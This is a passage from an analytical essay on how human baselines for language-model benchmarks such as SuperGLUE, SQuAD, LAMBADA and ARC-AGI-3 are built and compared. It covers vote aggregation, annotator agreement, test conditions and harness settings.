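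Testing people in a supervised room is the most dependable way to prevent outside help, if someone checks for phones. It costs more, and the people who can attend are usually a less varied group than an online sample. Researchers could recruit one group and randomly assign each member to take the test under supervision or online. If the online participants scored much higher on the same items, outside help would be a likely reason, and the supervised score would be the safer baseline for unaided performance.

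## Combining and scoring the answers

Researchers have to turn many people's answers into one score. In CLUE's app-sorting task, the majority vote of the three annotators put people about three points ahead of the best model. The average of their individual scores, about 61%, would have put people about two points behind it.

The average score estimates how one person from the group would do. A vote among annotators estimates how several people would do if they answered separately and went with the most common answer. The best individual's score shows what at least one person could do. Researchers can also score one annotator against the others, which is useful when the annotators' own answers are the only gold labels.

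SuperGLUE mixes these methods. Declerck and colleagues point out that the human score of 80% on Word-in-Context is the average of four people's scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%, while most of the other tasks use a majority vote. The suite's overall human score of 89.8 therefore doesn't measure the performance of a typical person or a panel.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no item, each has a probability *p* of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The vote is right if at least three of them are right. All five are right with probability *p*⁵. Exactly four can be right in five ways, because any one of the five can be the one who is wrong, and exactly three can be right in ten ways. The probability that the vote is right is therefore

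*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

If each person is right 92% of the time, this comes to 0.6591 + 0.2866 + 0.0498, or about 99.5%. The table gives the result for other values of *p*.

| Each person's accuracy | Accuracy of a five-person vote |
|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 68.3% |
| 86% | 97.8% |
| 92% | 99.5% |

Combining answers by majority vote raises the human score only if people are right more than half the time. It lowers the score on items that mislead most people.

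The 86% row applies to LAMBADA, where one reader scored 86% and OpenAI's table lists human performance as "95%+". If five such readers made independent mistakes, their vote would score about 98%, so both figures could be right, one for a single reader and the other for a panel. The formula slightly underestimates the panel's score here, because readers who guess a word freely may make different wrong guesses, which lets the right word win with only two votes. But nobody seems to have run such a panel, and readers of the same passage probably wouldn't make independent mistakes.

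### When people make the same mistakes

In practice, majority voting usually raises accuracy much less than the formula predicts. On QuALITY, the test of long articles, individual readers without a time limit scored 91.2%. If three such readers made independent mistakes, their majority vote would score at least 97.8%, but the vote of three new readers scored 93.5%. The 91.2% figure was slightly too high, but that is unlikely to explain all of the shortfall.

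The more likely reason is that some items mislead most people. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no items, and each person gets 98% of the 90 straightforward items right but only 38% of the 10 misleading ones. Individuals still average 92%. A majority vote of five people gets almost all the straightforward items right but only about 28% of the misleading ones, for a total of 92.8%. The vote adds less than one point, compared with 7.5 points if every item were equally hard.

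Wrong gold labels have the same effect, because adding careful readers to the panel won't correct them. To predict what a vote would score, researchers therefore need to know both how accurate individuals are and how often they miss the same items.

### Ties and rating scales

A vote also needs a rule for ties. Five voters can't tie between two options, but MNLI, the entailment task in GLUE, has three options, and about 2% of its items ended in a tie between two of them. Nangia and Bowman broke each tie by choosing the label that was more common in the development data. This is reasonable, though it uses information about the labels that the workers didn't supply. It could change the score by at most two points, and probably changed it by less than one.

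When workers answer on a rating scale, the human answer can also depend on whether their ratings are grouped into categories before or after the vote. For CommitmentBank, a SuperGLUE task about how certain a speaker is that something is true, workers chose a number from 1 (certainly true) to 7 (certainly false). Wang and colleagues grouped the numbers into three categories, then took the majority vote. Suppose that ratings of 1 to 3 count as "true" and 4 counts as "uncertain", and five workers answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Grouping first gives "true" by three votes to two, but taking the most common rating first gives 4, which counts as "uncertain".

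### Human scores on Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can resolve only with everyday knowledge. One of SuperGLUE's examples is "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of styrofoam", in which "it" must be the table. Published human scores on these puzzles range from 92.1% to 100%. The 92.1% figure comes from a 2015 study by David Bender, which Nangia and Bowman cite.

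| Version | Items people answered | Method | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender's study | The original public puzzles | Average of crowdworkers | 92.1% |
| GLUE | 145 sentence pairs | Majority vote of five | 95.9% |
| SuperGLUE | 146 yes-or-no questions | Majority vote of five | 100% |

(Declerck and colleagues say that people answered 100 test items in this SuperGLUE task, as in others, but the appendix to the SuperGLUE paper says that workers answered the full test set.)

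Voting could explain the whole difference between 92.1% and 100%. If five workers are each right 92.1% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote should get fewer than one of the 146 items wrong on average, with about a 53% chance of getting them all right. But the same assumptions can't explain GLUE's score of 95.9% on 145 items, which means the vote was wrong on six. The chance of six or more errors would be about 1 in 20,000.

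Shared mistakes could explain GLUE's score. If everyone misses the same 4% of the items and makes independent mistakes on the rest, individuals who average 92.1% would score 95.9% as a panel of five. GLUE's data also contain direct evidence of shared mistakes. When all five workers agreed, their answer was wrong on 2.5% of the items. If their mistakes were independent, five people who are each right 92% of the time would all miss the same item about three times in a million.

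So voting can explain either score alone, but not both unless something else also differed between the two tests. Chance is a possible but weak explanation, because if the tests were equally hard, all six errors would fall in the same test only about 3% of the time.

The format probably affected the scores. GLUE turns each puzzle into a pair of sentences, and workers judge whether the second follows from the first. In SuperGLUE, they judge directly whether the pronoun refers to a given word or phrase. A cautious worker may be sure that "it" in the styrofoam sentence refers to the table, but still think the sentence doesn't strictly imply that the table was made of styrofoam. SuperGLUE also selected its workers more strictly than GLUE. Both differences would raise SuperGLUE's score, but the published totals don't show by how much.

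Differences in the items are harder to assess. GLUE's version is based on private data made for the original challenge. The challenge's creators also supplied SuperGLUE's test items, which come from fiction books. The two sets may overlap, in which case the items explain little of the difference between the two human scores. Bender's participants answered the public puzzles, which may be harder or easier than the items in those sets.

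The choice of baseline affects the comparison with models. The best of the five leading SuperGLUE systems in 2023 scored 98.6% on these puzzles, or 144 out of 146. That was two items behind the SuperGLUE panel but more than six points ahead of Bender's average crowdworker. Researchers would need the individual scores of SuperGLUE's workers on the same 146 items to find out how much of the difference between the two human scores comes from voting.

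### Scoring people against each other

Scoring one annotator against another measures how often they agree, which can be well below how often each is right. Suppose two people each get 92% of yes-or-no items right and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.92² + 0.08² = 85.3% of the time. If one person's answers serve as the gold labels, the other will appear only 85% accurate.

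The same calculation can be reversed to estimate accuracy from agreement. Nangia and Bowman cite an agreement rate of 80% for the first of the datasets that make up RTE, another entailment task. If annotators made mistakes independently, that rate would mean that each was right about 89% of the time. Shared mistakes raise the agreement rate, because two people who misread an item in the same way count as agreeing. An agreement rate can therefore be above or below true accuracy, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

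Each answer in SQuAD1.1 consists of words that a worker highlighted in a passage, and each question in the test set has at least three answers from different workers. To estimate human performance, *SQuAD* treated the second answer to each question as the human answer and the others as the correct ones. People scored 77.0% on exact match, which requires the human answer to be identical to one of the others, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

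Most mismatches, according to the paper, came from including or leaving out inessential words, as when one worker highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". The paper therefore also reports F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of words in the human answer that also appear in the gold answer, and *R* is the share of words in the gold answer that also appear in the human answer. If "monsoon trough" is the human answer and the longer phrase is the gold answer, *P* is 1 and *R* is 2/4, since "the" doesn't count. F1 is then 0.67, while exact match gives zero. People's average F1 was 86.8%, almost ten points above their exact-match score.

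F1 also varied with the type of answer. On the development set, people scored 93.9% when the answer was a date and 82.4% when it was a verb phrase. Workers have fewer plausible places to start and stop highlighting a date than a verb phrase, so some of this gap probably reflects which words they chose to highlight rather than how well they understood the passage.

Scores also tend to rise with the number of gold answers, because matching any one of them is enough. Suppose that 70% of workers would highlight "monsoon trough" and 30% the longer phrase. A randomly chosen worker would match at least one of two other workers 79% of the time, and at least one of four others 92% of the time. The same people would score 13 points higher only because the researchers had collected more answers.

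A model may also have more answers to match than a person does. *SQuAD* describes holding back an answer only for the human score, so a model can presumably match any of the three. In the monsoon example, a model that always chose the more common wording would match at least one of three answers 97% of the time, compared with 79% for the person, even if it understood the passage no better.

### Two human scores for SQuAD

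The human scores in the SQuAD paper are lower than those on Stanford University's leaderboard for the benchmark. Both sets of scores are attributed to the same 2016 work, but the paper's are for version 1.0 of the dataset and the leaderboard's are for version 1.1. The last row is for SQuAD2.0, which includes unanswerable questions.

| Version and source | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, paper | 77.0% | 86.8% |
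| 1.1, leaderboard | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| 2.0, leaderboard | 86.8% | 89.5% |

The human score rose by about five points, but neither the leaderboard nor *Know What You Don't Know*, which also gives the higher figures for version 1.1, explains why. Collecting more gold answers per question or correcting faulty ones would raise the score. The score also depended on which questions were used. In the original paper, people's exact-match score was 80.3% on the development set, three points higher than on the test set.

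The difference is large enough to change a conclusion. *Know What You Don't Know* reports that DocQA, a reading system, scored 78.6% on version 1.1 when given extra word representations. This was below the human score for that version but above the human score of 77.0% in the original paper. Anyone who compared the model's leaderboard score with the original paper's human score would have reported that the model had outperformed people.

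For SQuAD2.0, the researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority vote. If there was a tie, they chose an answer over "unanswerable", and a shorter answer over a longer one.

People's exact-match score is 4.5 points higher on SQuAD2.0 than on SQuAD1.1, but they didn't necessarily find the new questions easier. The vote removes some individual mistakes and unusual wording. About half of the test questions are also unanswerable, and for those a person only has to say so, with no wording to match. That helps explain why exact match and F1 are less than three points apart on SQuAD2.0, compared with nine on SQuAD1.1.

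A better way to score people against each other is to compare each annotator's answers with the other annotators' answers and average the scores. This uses all the answers and doesn't depend on which worker happened to be second. For a fair comparison, researchers should score the model against the same reduced sets of gold answers.

### Exact match on open answers

LAMBADA has only one gold answer per passage, so exact match is stricter there than on SQuAD. In one passage, the narrator enjoys toast, fruit and cold water for breakfast, and the last sentence is "It almost made up for the lack of ___". The gold answer is "coffee", so a reader who writes "tea" is marked wrong despite having understood the scene. In another passage, a man whose mother has died says that he became "lonely", and a reader who writes "lonesome" would also be marked wrong.

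Paperno and colleagues rejected synonyms partly because of cost. They also say it is hard to decide which other words fit a passage when the aim is to separate passages that need the wider context from those that don't. If "tea" and "milk" had counted as correct, more people would have guessed correctly from the last sentence alone, and the filter would have discarded more passages. Accepting synonyms would also have affected people's scores on the passages that remained.

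The problem is smaller here than in ordinary text because the filter kept only passages where two readers had already found the exact word. A third reader may still prefer a different word. The reader who scored 86% missed 14 of 100 passages. If five of those guesses were sensible alternatives, a rule that accepted them would have given a score of 91%.

Voting doesn't necessarily recover the word the novelist chose, because it selects the word that readers favour. If the novelist wrote "coffee", a vote will correct a few readers who guess "tea", but if most readers guess "tea", the vote will be wrong even though some individuals were right.

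Researchers can instead allow several guesses, which raised people's accuracy by nine points on the Chinese test modelled on LAMBADA. But extra guesses also help people who didn't understand the passage, so the gain isn't only due to synonyms. More directly, other people can judge whether each answer marked wrong fits the passage, without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. Judging a hundred answers this way would take much less work than checking every possible synonym in a dataset of 10,000 passages.

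### How a new estimate replaced the Children's Book Test score

The Children's Book Test avoids the synonym problem by offering ten candidate words. Its two sets of human figures differ because of which items people answered and how researchers combined the results with a model's.

The first human score was 81.6% for both missing names and missing common nouns. In the later study by Bajgar and colleagues, people answered only questions that a group of models had got wrong, and got 82% of the common nouns and 66% of the names right. Each of the ten participants had different questions, so only one person answered each question.

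The researchers then estimated how often either the models or a person would be right. If the models' accuracy is *M*, and people get a share *H* of the models' misses right, the estimate is

*M* + (1 − *M*) × *H*

The models scored 85.7% on the common nouns in the validation set. People could answer 82% of the 14.3% that the models missed, which adds 11.7 points and gives 97.4%. The table shows the same calculation for both types of word on the validation and test sets. The questions given to people came from the validation set, so the test-set figures rely on people doing equally well on the questions the models missed in that set.

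| Missing word | Data | Models alone | Models or a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common noun | Validation | 85.7% | 97.4% |
| Common noun | Test | 83.7% | 97.1% |
| Name | Validation | 82.3% | 94.0% |
| Name | Test | 78.4% | 92.7% |

Bajgar and colleagues summarise these results as over 96% for common nouns and over 92% for names. With only 50 questions, the 82% could easily be off by ten points, but that would change the combined estimate for common nouns by only about 1.5 points, because most of that estimate comes from the models' score.

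These figures assume that people would have correctly answered every question the models got right, which nobody tested, so they are not human scores. For people to score 96% on the common nouns in the validation set, they would have to get about 98% of those questions right.

The study's results are compatible with the original human score. People correctly answered 82% of the common-noun questions the models had missed, nearly the same as the first group's 81.6% on all common-noun questions. If people also got about 82% of the other questions right, their overall score would still be about 82%. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that the first baseline may have been too low, but also note that machines may be able to answer some questions that people can't.

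The combined figures match the human scores in OpenAI's table for GPT-2. In a chart note in the accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) confirm that they took the human scores from Bajgar and colleagues "instead of the much lower estimates from the original paper".

GPT-2 scored 93.3% on common nouns and 89.1% on names. Radford and colleagues write that larger models close most of the gap to human performance. But people actually scored 81.6%, so GPT-2 was already 11.7 points ahead on common nouns and 7.5 points ahead on names, although people answered test questions and GPT-2 answered validation questions. The higher human figures in the column made GPT-2 look less impressive, so OpenAI was not exaggerating its model's success, but a heading such as "estimated ceiling" would have been more accurate.

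### Publishing the individual answers

Most of the uncertainty about these scores would disappear if researchers published every individual answer. A table with one row per answer is enough if it gives the item, a random code for the annotator, their exact answer, and the gold label at the time. Researchers should also publish the rule for ties and say which annotators they excluded and why.

With that table, anyone could calculate the average, the vote and the best individual score, and see how often people made the same mistakes. They could also accept synonyms, correct a faulty label or score each annotator against the others without testing anyone again. For the Children's Book Test, the table would also need some questions that the models had answered correctly. Fifty of each type would have been enough to estimate roughly how people do on the whole test.

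## Giving people and models the same test

Even a carefully combined human score can mislead if the model took a different test. The table lists eight things that researchers need to match, or at least report, and one way each can differ.

| What to match | How the two tests can differ |
|---|---|
| Items | People answer a sample, while the model answers every item and may have met some in training |
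| Instructions | People read a description of the task, while the model gets only the passage |
| Examples | People practise on 20 or 30 items, while the model trains on thousands or sees none |
| Context | People can reread a whole article, while the model receives extracts |
| Answer format | People can write anything, while the model has to choose from a list |
| Tools | People can search the web, while the model answers from memory |
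| Attempts | People answer once, while the model's best of several tries counts |
| Scoring | People have to match one of two gold answers, while the model can match any of three |

Some of these differences favour people and others favour the model, so they don't push every comparison in the same direction.

### Performance and ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. The side that scores lower may lack the ability, or something superficial about the test may have kept it from showing that ability.

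Developmental psychologists face this problem with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When they watch a puppet show instead, they stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, apparently because they expect unsupported objects to fall.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a suitable version of the task. Most of the examples come from image recognition, where each remedy has changed an earlier result.

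Changes to a photograph of a cat that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network label it a dog. Some researchers took this as evidence that networks and people process images in very different ways. Elsayed and colleagues then put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, so the changes had to survive the blurring an eye introduces. The changes that still caused the error added doglike features that people could see, and people who were shown the picture only briefly also called it a dog.

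Networks also give confident labels, such as "crossword puzzle", to patterns that look meaningless to people. But the networks were limited to a fixed list of labels, whereas people could say that a pattern was meaningless. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list from the same set of labels, their choices matched the network's more often than chance. Part of the original difference therefore came from the answer format, although this result doesn't show that people saw a crossword puzzle.

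In the third example, people and networks had to recognise objects from small pieces cut from photographs. People did so almost perfectly until the pieces shrank past a certain size, when their accuracy collapsed, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers concluded that people rely on discrete features and networks don't. However, they had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose pieces by testing a network, its accuracy collapsed too.

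LAMBADA has a similar bias. People and models can read the same passages, but the filter kept only those that people had solved and that were hard for models. This makes LAMBADA a poor test of whether people or models are better at predicting words in general.

A fairer test can also confirm that people and models differ. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial, and all nine scored at or near chance. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and limiting the networks' visual input could hardly have helped them. Firestone concludes that these networks really lacked the ability.

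A high score can also overstate how well a system reads. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of several question-answering systems, which found that the systems matched candidate answers to information they had already stored, without reading the passage.

People who use a model may reasonably care more about its performance, because a wrong answer is still wrong even if the model could have given the right one under better conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommends testing with the settings used in the company's own products, because those best match real use.

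This reply doesn't refute Firestone, who asks whether machines and people have similar abilities and treats building useful machines as a separate matter. An employer deciding whether to replace a translator should test the product as sold against a translator with the usual dictionaries and deadlines, even though the conditions are unequal, but a psychologist who wants to know whether a model understands grammar should make the conditions as equal as possible.

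The performance developers get from the same model can also vary with the programming interface they use. OpenAI advises developers to switch from an older interface to a newer one that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. Those who stay on the older one may get worse performance.

### Telling a model that the sentence ends

Models, like annotators, are tested under a protocol, and changing it has raised the LAMBADA scores of two different models by about ten points each. The people who took LAMBADA knew they were guessing the last word of a passage. A language model given the passage without that word has no indication that only one word is missing, because it is trained to continue text, and the text could continue for several more words.

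Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 guessed 52.66% of the final words correctly when it just continued the passage. Most of its errors were valid continuations of the sentence but couldn't have ended it. After "I would want you to have a", for example, a model might reasonably predict "very", which couldn't be the last word. Accuracy rose to 63.24% when the researchers added a stop-word filter, which excludes common function words such as "the" and "very".

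OpenAI's table lists that score beside "95%+" for people. GPT-2 beat the previous record of 59.23% only with the filter. The earlier system had a different advantage, because its developers had restricted its answers to words that appeared in the passage. Radford and colleagues say this restriction would have hurt GPT-2, since 19% of the answers don't appear there.

A stop-word filter gives a model only part of what a human reader knows, because it can't exclude an adjective such as "difficult", which also needs another word after it. For GPT-3, released in 2020, the developers instead rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put some solved ones at the start of the prompt. One read "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", followed by a blank, an arrow and the answer "Bob". The model could infer from these examples that each answer was exactly one word.

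| Model | What it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The passage | 52.66% |
| GPT-2 | The passage, with function words excluded as answers | 63.24% |
| GPT-3 | No solved examples (zero-shot) | 76.2% |
| GPT-3 | One solved fill-in-the-blank example | 72.5% |
| GPT-3 | Several solved fill-in-the-blank examples (few-shot) | 86.4% |

Adding one example to the prompt lowered GPT-3's score by almost four points, while adding several raised it by ten. A single example may not have been enough for the model to recognise the pattern. The few-shot prompt lowered the score of the smallest model in the GPT-3 family by almost 20 points, so a prompt that helps one model can make another look less capable than it is.

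The choice of prompt changes how a model compares with people. The single reader tested by Chu and colleagues correctly guessed 86 of 100 words. GPT-3 scored about ten points lower than that reader when its prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it contained several.

The few-shot score is the better match for Chu's reader, who knew that one word was missing and that it came last. The match may still be imperfect, since the reader may have seen no solved examples. GPT-3's developers also found a significant minority of LAMBADA in its training data, although their analysis suggested that this had a negligible effect on the score.

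A researcher could also test people under the models' original condition by showing them a passage and asking for the next word without saying that it ends the sentence. Some people would probably answer with an adjective or "very", and their accuracy would drop for the same reason that GPT-2's did.

### Letting a model remember its own reasoning

More recent models show even larger effects on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the human reference, which is the number that human players needed. A model can therefore lose points by taking too many actions as well as by failing.

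A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. On the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. OpenAI found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

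OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it later tested a newer model both ways. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's scores on each setup for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November 2026.

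| Model | Standard setup | Setup that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness also changes how much reasoning effort affects the score. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize requested. On the adapted harness, the range was only 96.7% to 99.9%.

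The adapted harness doesn't contain any knowledge of the games. It lets the model keep what it has already worked out. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the high score to this software, but it would be odd to attribute a person's score to being allowed to remember their own thoughts.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended the standard harness to OpenAI by saying that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but a weaker one for comparing models with people, because a setup shared by every model may still be very different from the conditions people had.

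The roughly 500 members of the public ARC Prize tested could remember why they had made each move, so the adapted setup is closer to their situation in that respect. Other differences remain. People had no scratch pad, whereas the models could keep written notes. People also attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. ARC Prize tried a third setup in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize says those results measure the model and its tools together, since the people had no such tools.

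Comparing scores from different test setups can exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, in the same column. The earlier figure comes from the standard harness, and the later one matches the score from the adapted harness. On the standard harness alone, the score still rose from about 8% to 63%.

Even a score of 70% may be at or above human level. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the published records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% under the same scoring rule. If that estimate is roughly right for the games ARC Prize used to score the models, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than the average tester on both setups.

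### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris and colleagues compared people and models on the task that language models are trained to do, using text that, unlike LAMBADA's, had not been selected for difficulty.

The 60 participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory and members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. Each worked through a random stretch of a web page one token at a time, guessing the next token and then seeing the right one. Across 18,530 guesses, the participants averaged 29% accuracy, while GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, scored higher than every participant.

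Practice didn't help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. But five hours is very little compared with a model's training. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text, which by our calculation would take a person about 50 years to read without a break.

Having to answer in tokens may have put people at a further disadvantage, because the participants hadn't studied how the system divides text. The website stopped them from entering anything that wasn't a token, and the researchers excluded the 6.3% of cases where the right answer was invisible or impossible to type, such as a line break.

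To see how much word pieces mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues recalculated the scores using only tokens that were complete words, which made up 62% of the data. This narrowed the gap considerably. It may have narrowed because people had trouble with word pieces, which would be a superficial handicap in Firestone's sense. But the filter also removed many rare names, and models may estimate better than people how often those occur, so some of the narrowing may have come from dropping items on which models had a real advantage.

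Counting first guesses also ignores the probabilities that a model assigns. Perplexity uses them, but people can't be asked directly what probability they give the right token, because the question would reveal which token is right.

The researchers therefore designed a separate game for 54 participants. Each round showed up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token. One was the real next token, and the other came from a small version of GPT-2. Participants estimated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one by choosing from eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%. Someone who chose 80% was treating that candidate as four times as likely as the other.

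Enough of these comparisons determine the probability that a person gives to the right token *y*. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the number of times as likely as *y* the person considers token *x*, then

probability of *y* = 1 / Σ *r*(*x*, *y*)

where the sum covers every possible token, including *y* itself. Suppose that only three words are possible and the right one is "tea". If a reader considers "coffee" three times as likely as "tea", and "milk" exactly as likely, the sum is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so the reader gives "tea" a probability of 20%.

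There were about 50,000 tokens, too many for people to make every comparison. The researchers therefore estimated the sum from roughly ten tokens that GPT-2 had generated for each passage. They gave a ratio more weight if GPT-2 had been unlikely to generate its token, because such tokens represent many others that were not sampled.

Another problem with the design was that participants could try to spot which candidate looked machine-made instead of judging which was likelier to come next. The researchers chose a payoff rule under which the best strategy was to report the relative likelihoods honestly. They admit it is questionable whether people played optimally, and their method also assumes that all participants assign the same probabilities.

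The study scored language models with the same estimation procedure it used for people. People again did worse than relatively small models such as GPT-2-large. Tests on models with known scores suggested that the method could be off by as much as half a bit per token, but the difference between people and models was much larger.

The procedure is cumbersome, but it does require people to predict text. An earlier and often cited comparison put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, which would make people the better predictors. The human figure came from a study in which people rated whether sentences looked human-written. The study fitted a curve relating those ratings to the perplexity of much weaker models, then extended the curve far beyond the data. The two figures also came from different collections of text. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the comparison for these reasons,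 and the results of their own game suggest that models predict text better than people do.

Next-token prediction suits models because they are trained to do it. Shlegeris and colleagues argue that question-answering tests, by contrast, are unfair to models because predicting web text doesn't directly train them to answer questions. People normally read to find out what a text means and rarely have a reason to guess whether the next token will be "the" or "a". Their 29% score on next-token prediction is therefore good evidence that models predict text better than people do, but weak evidence about which of them understands it better.

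### The SuperGLUE audit

By 2023, language models appeared to have overtaken people on SuperGLUE. Declerck and colleagues compared the human scores with those of the five best systems and found that on six of the ten tasks, at least one system scored higher than people. People scored higher than all five systems on choosing causes and effects (COPA), word meanings (Word-in-Context), Winograd schemas and one of the two diagnostic sets.

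One system, Vega v2, was ahead on all six. But on the diagnostic set where people led, it scored −0.4 against their 76.6. This score is a correlation, so a value near zero means the system's answers were no better than random. Vega v2 scored 96.0 on RTE, a similar task, so the low score may reflect a fault in the submitted answers rather than an inability to do the task.

Declerck and colleagues object mainly that people and systems answered different items. On BoolQ, people answered 100 items, about 3% of the test set, while the systems answered the whole set. People answered about 21% of the test set on Word-in-Context and about 17% on RTE.

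Testing people on only a random sample of the items that systems are scored on may be a less serious problem than it sounds. The sampling makes the human score less precise, but it doesn't favour people or systems. Scoring the systems on only the items that people answered would easily correct the mismatch.

Differences in preparation are harder to correct. SuperGLUE's own workers saw up to 30 practice items, while the leading systems had trained on each task's labelled data. Declerck and colleagues noticed that in CommitmentBank, a statement is usually labelled true if it appears word for word in the passage, and false if the passage contains it in negated form. A system could learn that rule without understanding the passage. But people scored 95.8 on this task, so the rule can't have confused them much.

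Faulty labels may matter more on MultiRC, the reading test where the systems had their largest lead, 7.8 points. One of its questions asks what affects an object's motion. The gold labels mark "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Another item marks "80 years old" as a correct age for a man who, according to the passage, died at 81. A careful reader will lose points on such items, and a system that gains points on them isn't reading better. The audit doesn't count these errors, so it can't show how much of the lead they explain.

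Systems can also benefit from having seen the answers. On WebQuestions, a different benchmark, the model BART got 76% right when it answered from memory, but below 2% on items where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. A person who had memorised the questions would have a similar advantage, and few researchers would accept that person's score as a human baseline.

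ChatGPT, which hadn't trained on the individual tasks in the same way, did much worse. Declerck and colleagues quote its scores on five tasks for which it was given no examples.

| Task | ChatGPT, early 2023 | People | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.8 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CommitmentBank | 89.3 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | 58.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| RTE | 85.2 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| Word-in-Context | 64.6 | 80.0 | 77.7 |

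People beat ChatGPT on all five tasks and lost to the best trained system on three of them. Neither comparison is even, because the trained systems had far more preparation than people did, and ChatGPT had less. ChatGPT scored 58.0 on COPA, close to the 50 expected from guessing between two options. The prompt may partly explain that score, as it did GPT-3's lower score on LAMBADA.

The audit concludes that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but that without tests under the right conditions, nobody could claim that people were still better either. This is a fair reading of the 2023 evidence, but it doesn't show that people and models were equally good. It also doesn't describe current models, which are far more capable than the ChatGPT of early 2023.

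*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics of AI often score machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias called "anthropofabulation". OpenAI's untested "95%+" figure for human performance on LAMBADA may be an example. The objection applies less to SuperGLUE's human scores, which came from people who took the test.

Researchers can now compare people and models much more evenly, because current models can take long instructions. They could put SuperGLUE's written guidelines and the same 30 practice items into the prompt, then test the model on the 100 items the workers answered. Since the human score uses the majority vote of five workers, they could either compare the model with the workers' average individual score or combine the answers of five different models.

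## Judging whether a model has reached human level

Once people and a model have taken comparable tests, someone still has to decide what the two scores show. The decision takes five steps:

1. Name the people whose performance the human score represents.
2. Check that the people and the model worked under similar conditions.
3. Estimate the ceiling, which is the highest score that wrong and ambiguous gold labels allow.
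4. Calculate the uncertainty in both scores, including the variation from person to person.
5. State the narrowest claim that the results still support.

The 86% human score on LAMBADA comes from a single native speaker, which is enough to rule out most claims that a model has reached human level. GPT-3 scored 86.4% under fairly similar conditions, after several solved examples had shown it that one word was missing. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, scored 89.7%, also with solved examples. But the human answered 100 passages from the development set, while the models answered the test set.

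### Estimating the ceiling

Some gold labels are plainly wrong. One passage in SuperGLUE's MultiRC task is about the psychologist Albert Bandura, born in December 1925, who won the Grawemeyer Award at 82. Both 2007 and 2002 are labeled correct for the year of the award, though 2002 appears in the passage only as the date of an unrelated survey. Declerck and colleagues list this among SuperGLUE's errors.

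Other labels are ambiguous. A BoolQ passage explains that ornithologists tend to call the smaller species doves and the larger ones pigeons, but not consistently, and that some people use the two words interchangeably. The question is whether there is a difference between doves and pigeons, and the gold answer is no, though a reader could also defend yes.

Votes from several people can help distinguish wrong labels from ambiguous ones. The table shows how the 25 participants at the Copenhagen conference voted on the six Word-in-Context items.

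| Word | Contexts | "Same" | "Different" | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | a dead phone line; a dedicated line | 11 | 14 | Same |
| fall | fall asleep; fall to pieces | 7 | 17 | Same |
| picture | a depressing picture of Poland; no clear picture of himself | 18 | 7 | Different |
| love | a mother's love; the theatre as a first love | 9 | 16 | Different |
| work | dough that works easily; work the phones | 9 | 16 | Different |
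| take | take sugar; take a reading | 4 | 21 | Different |

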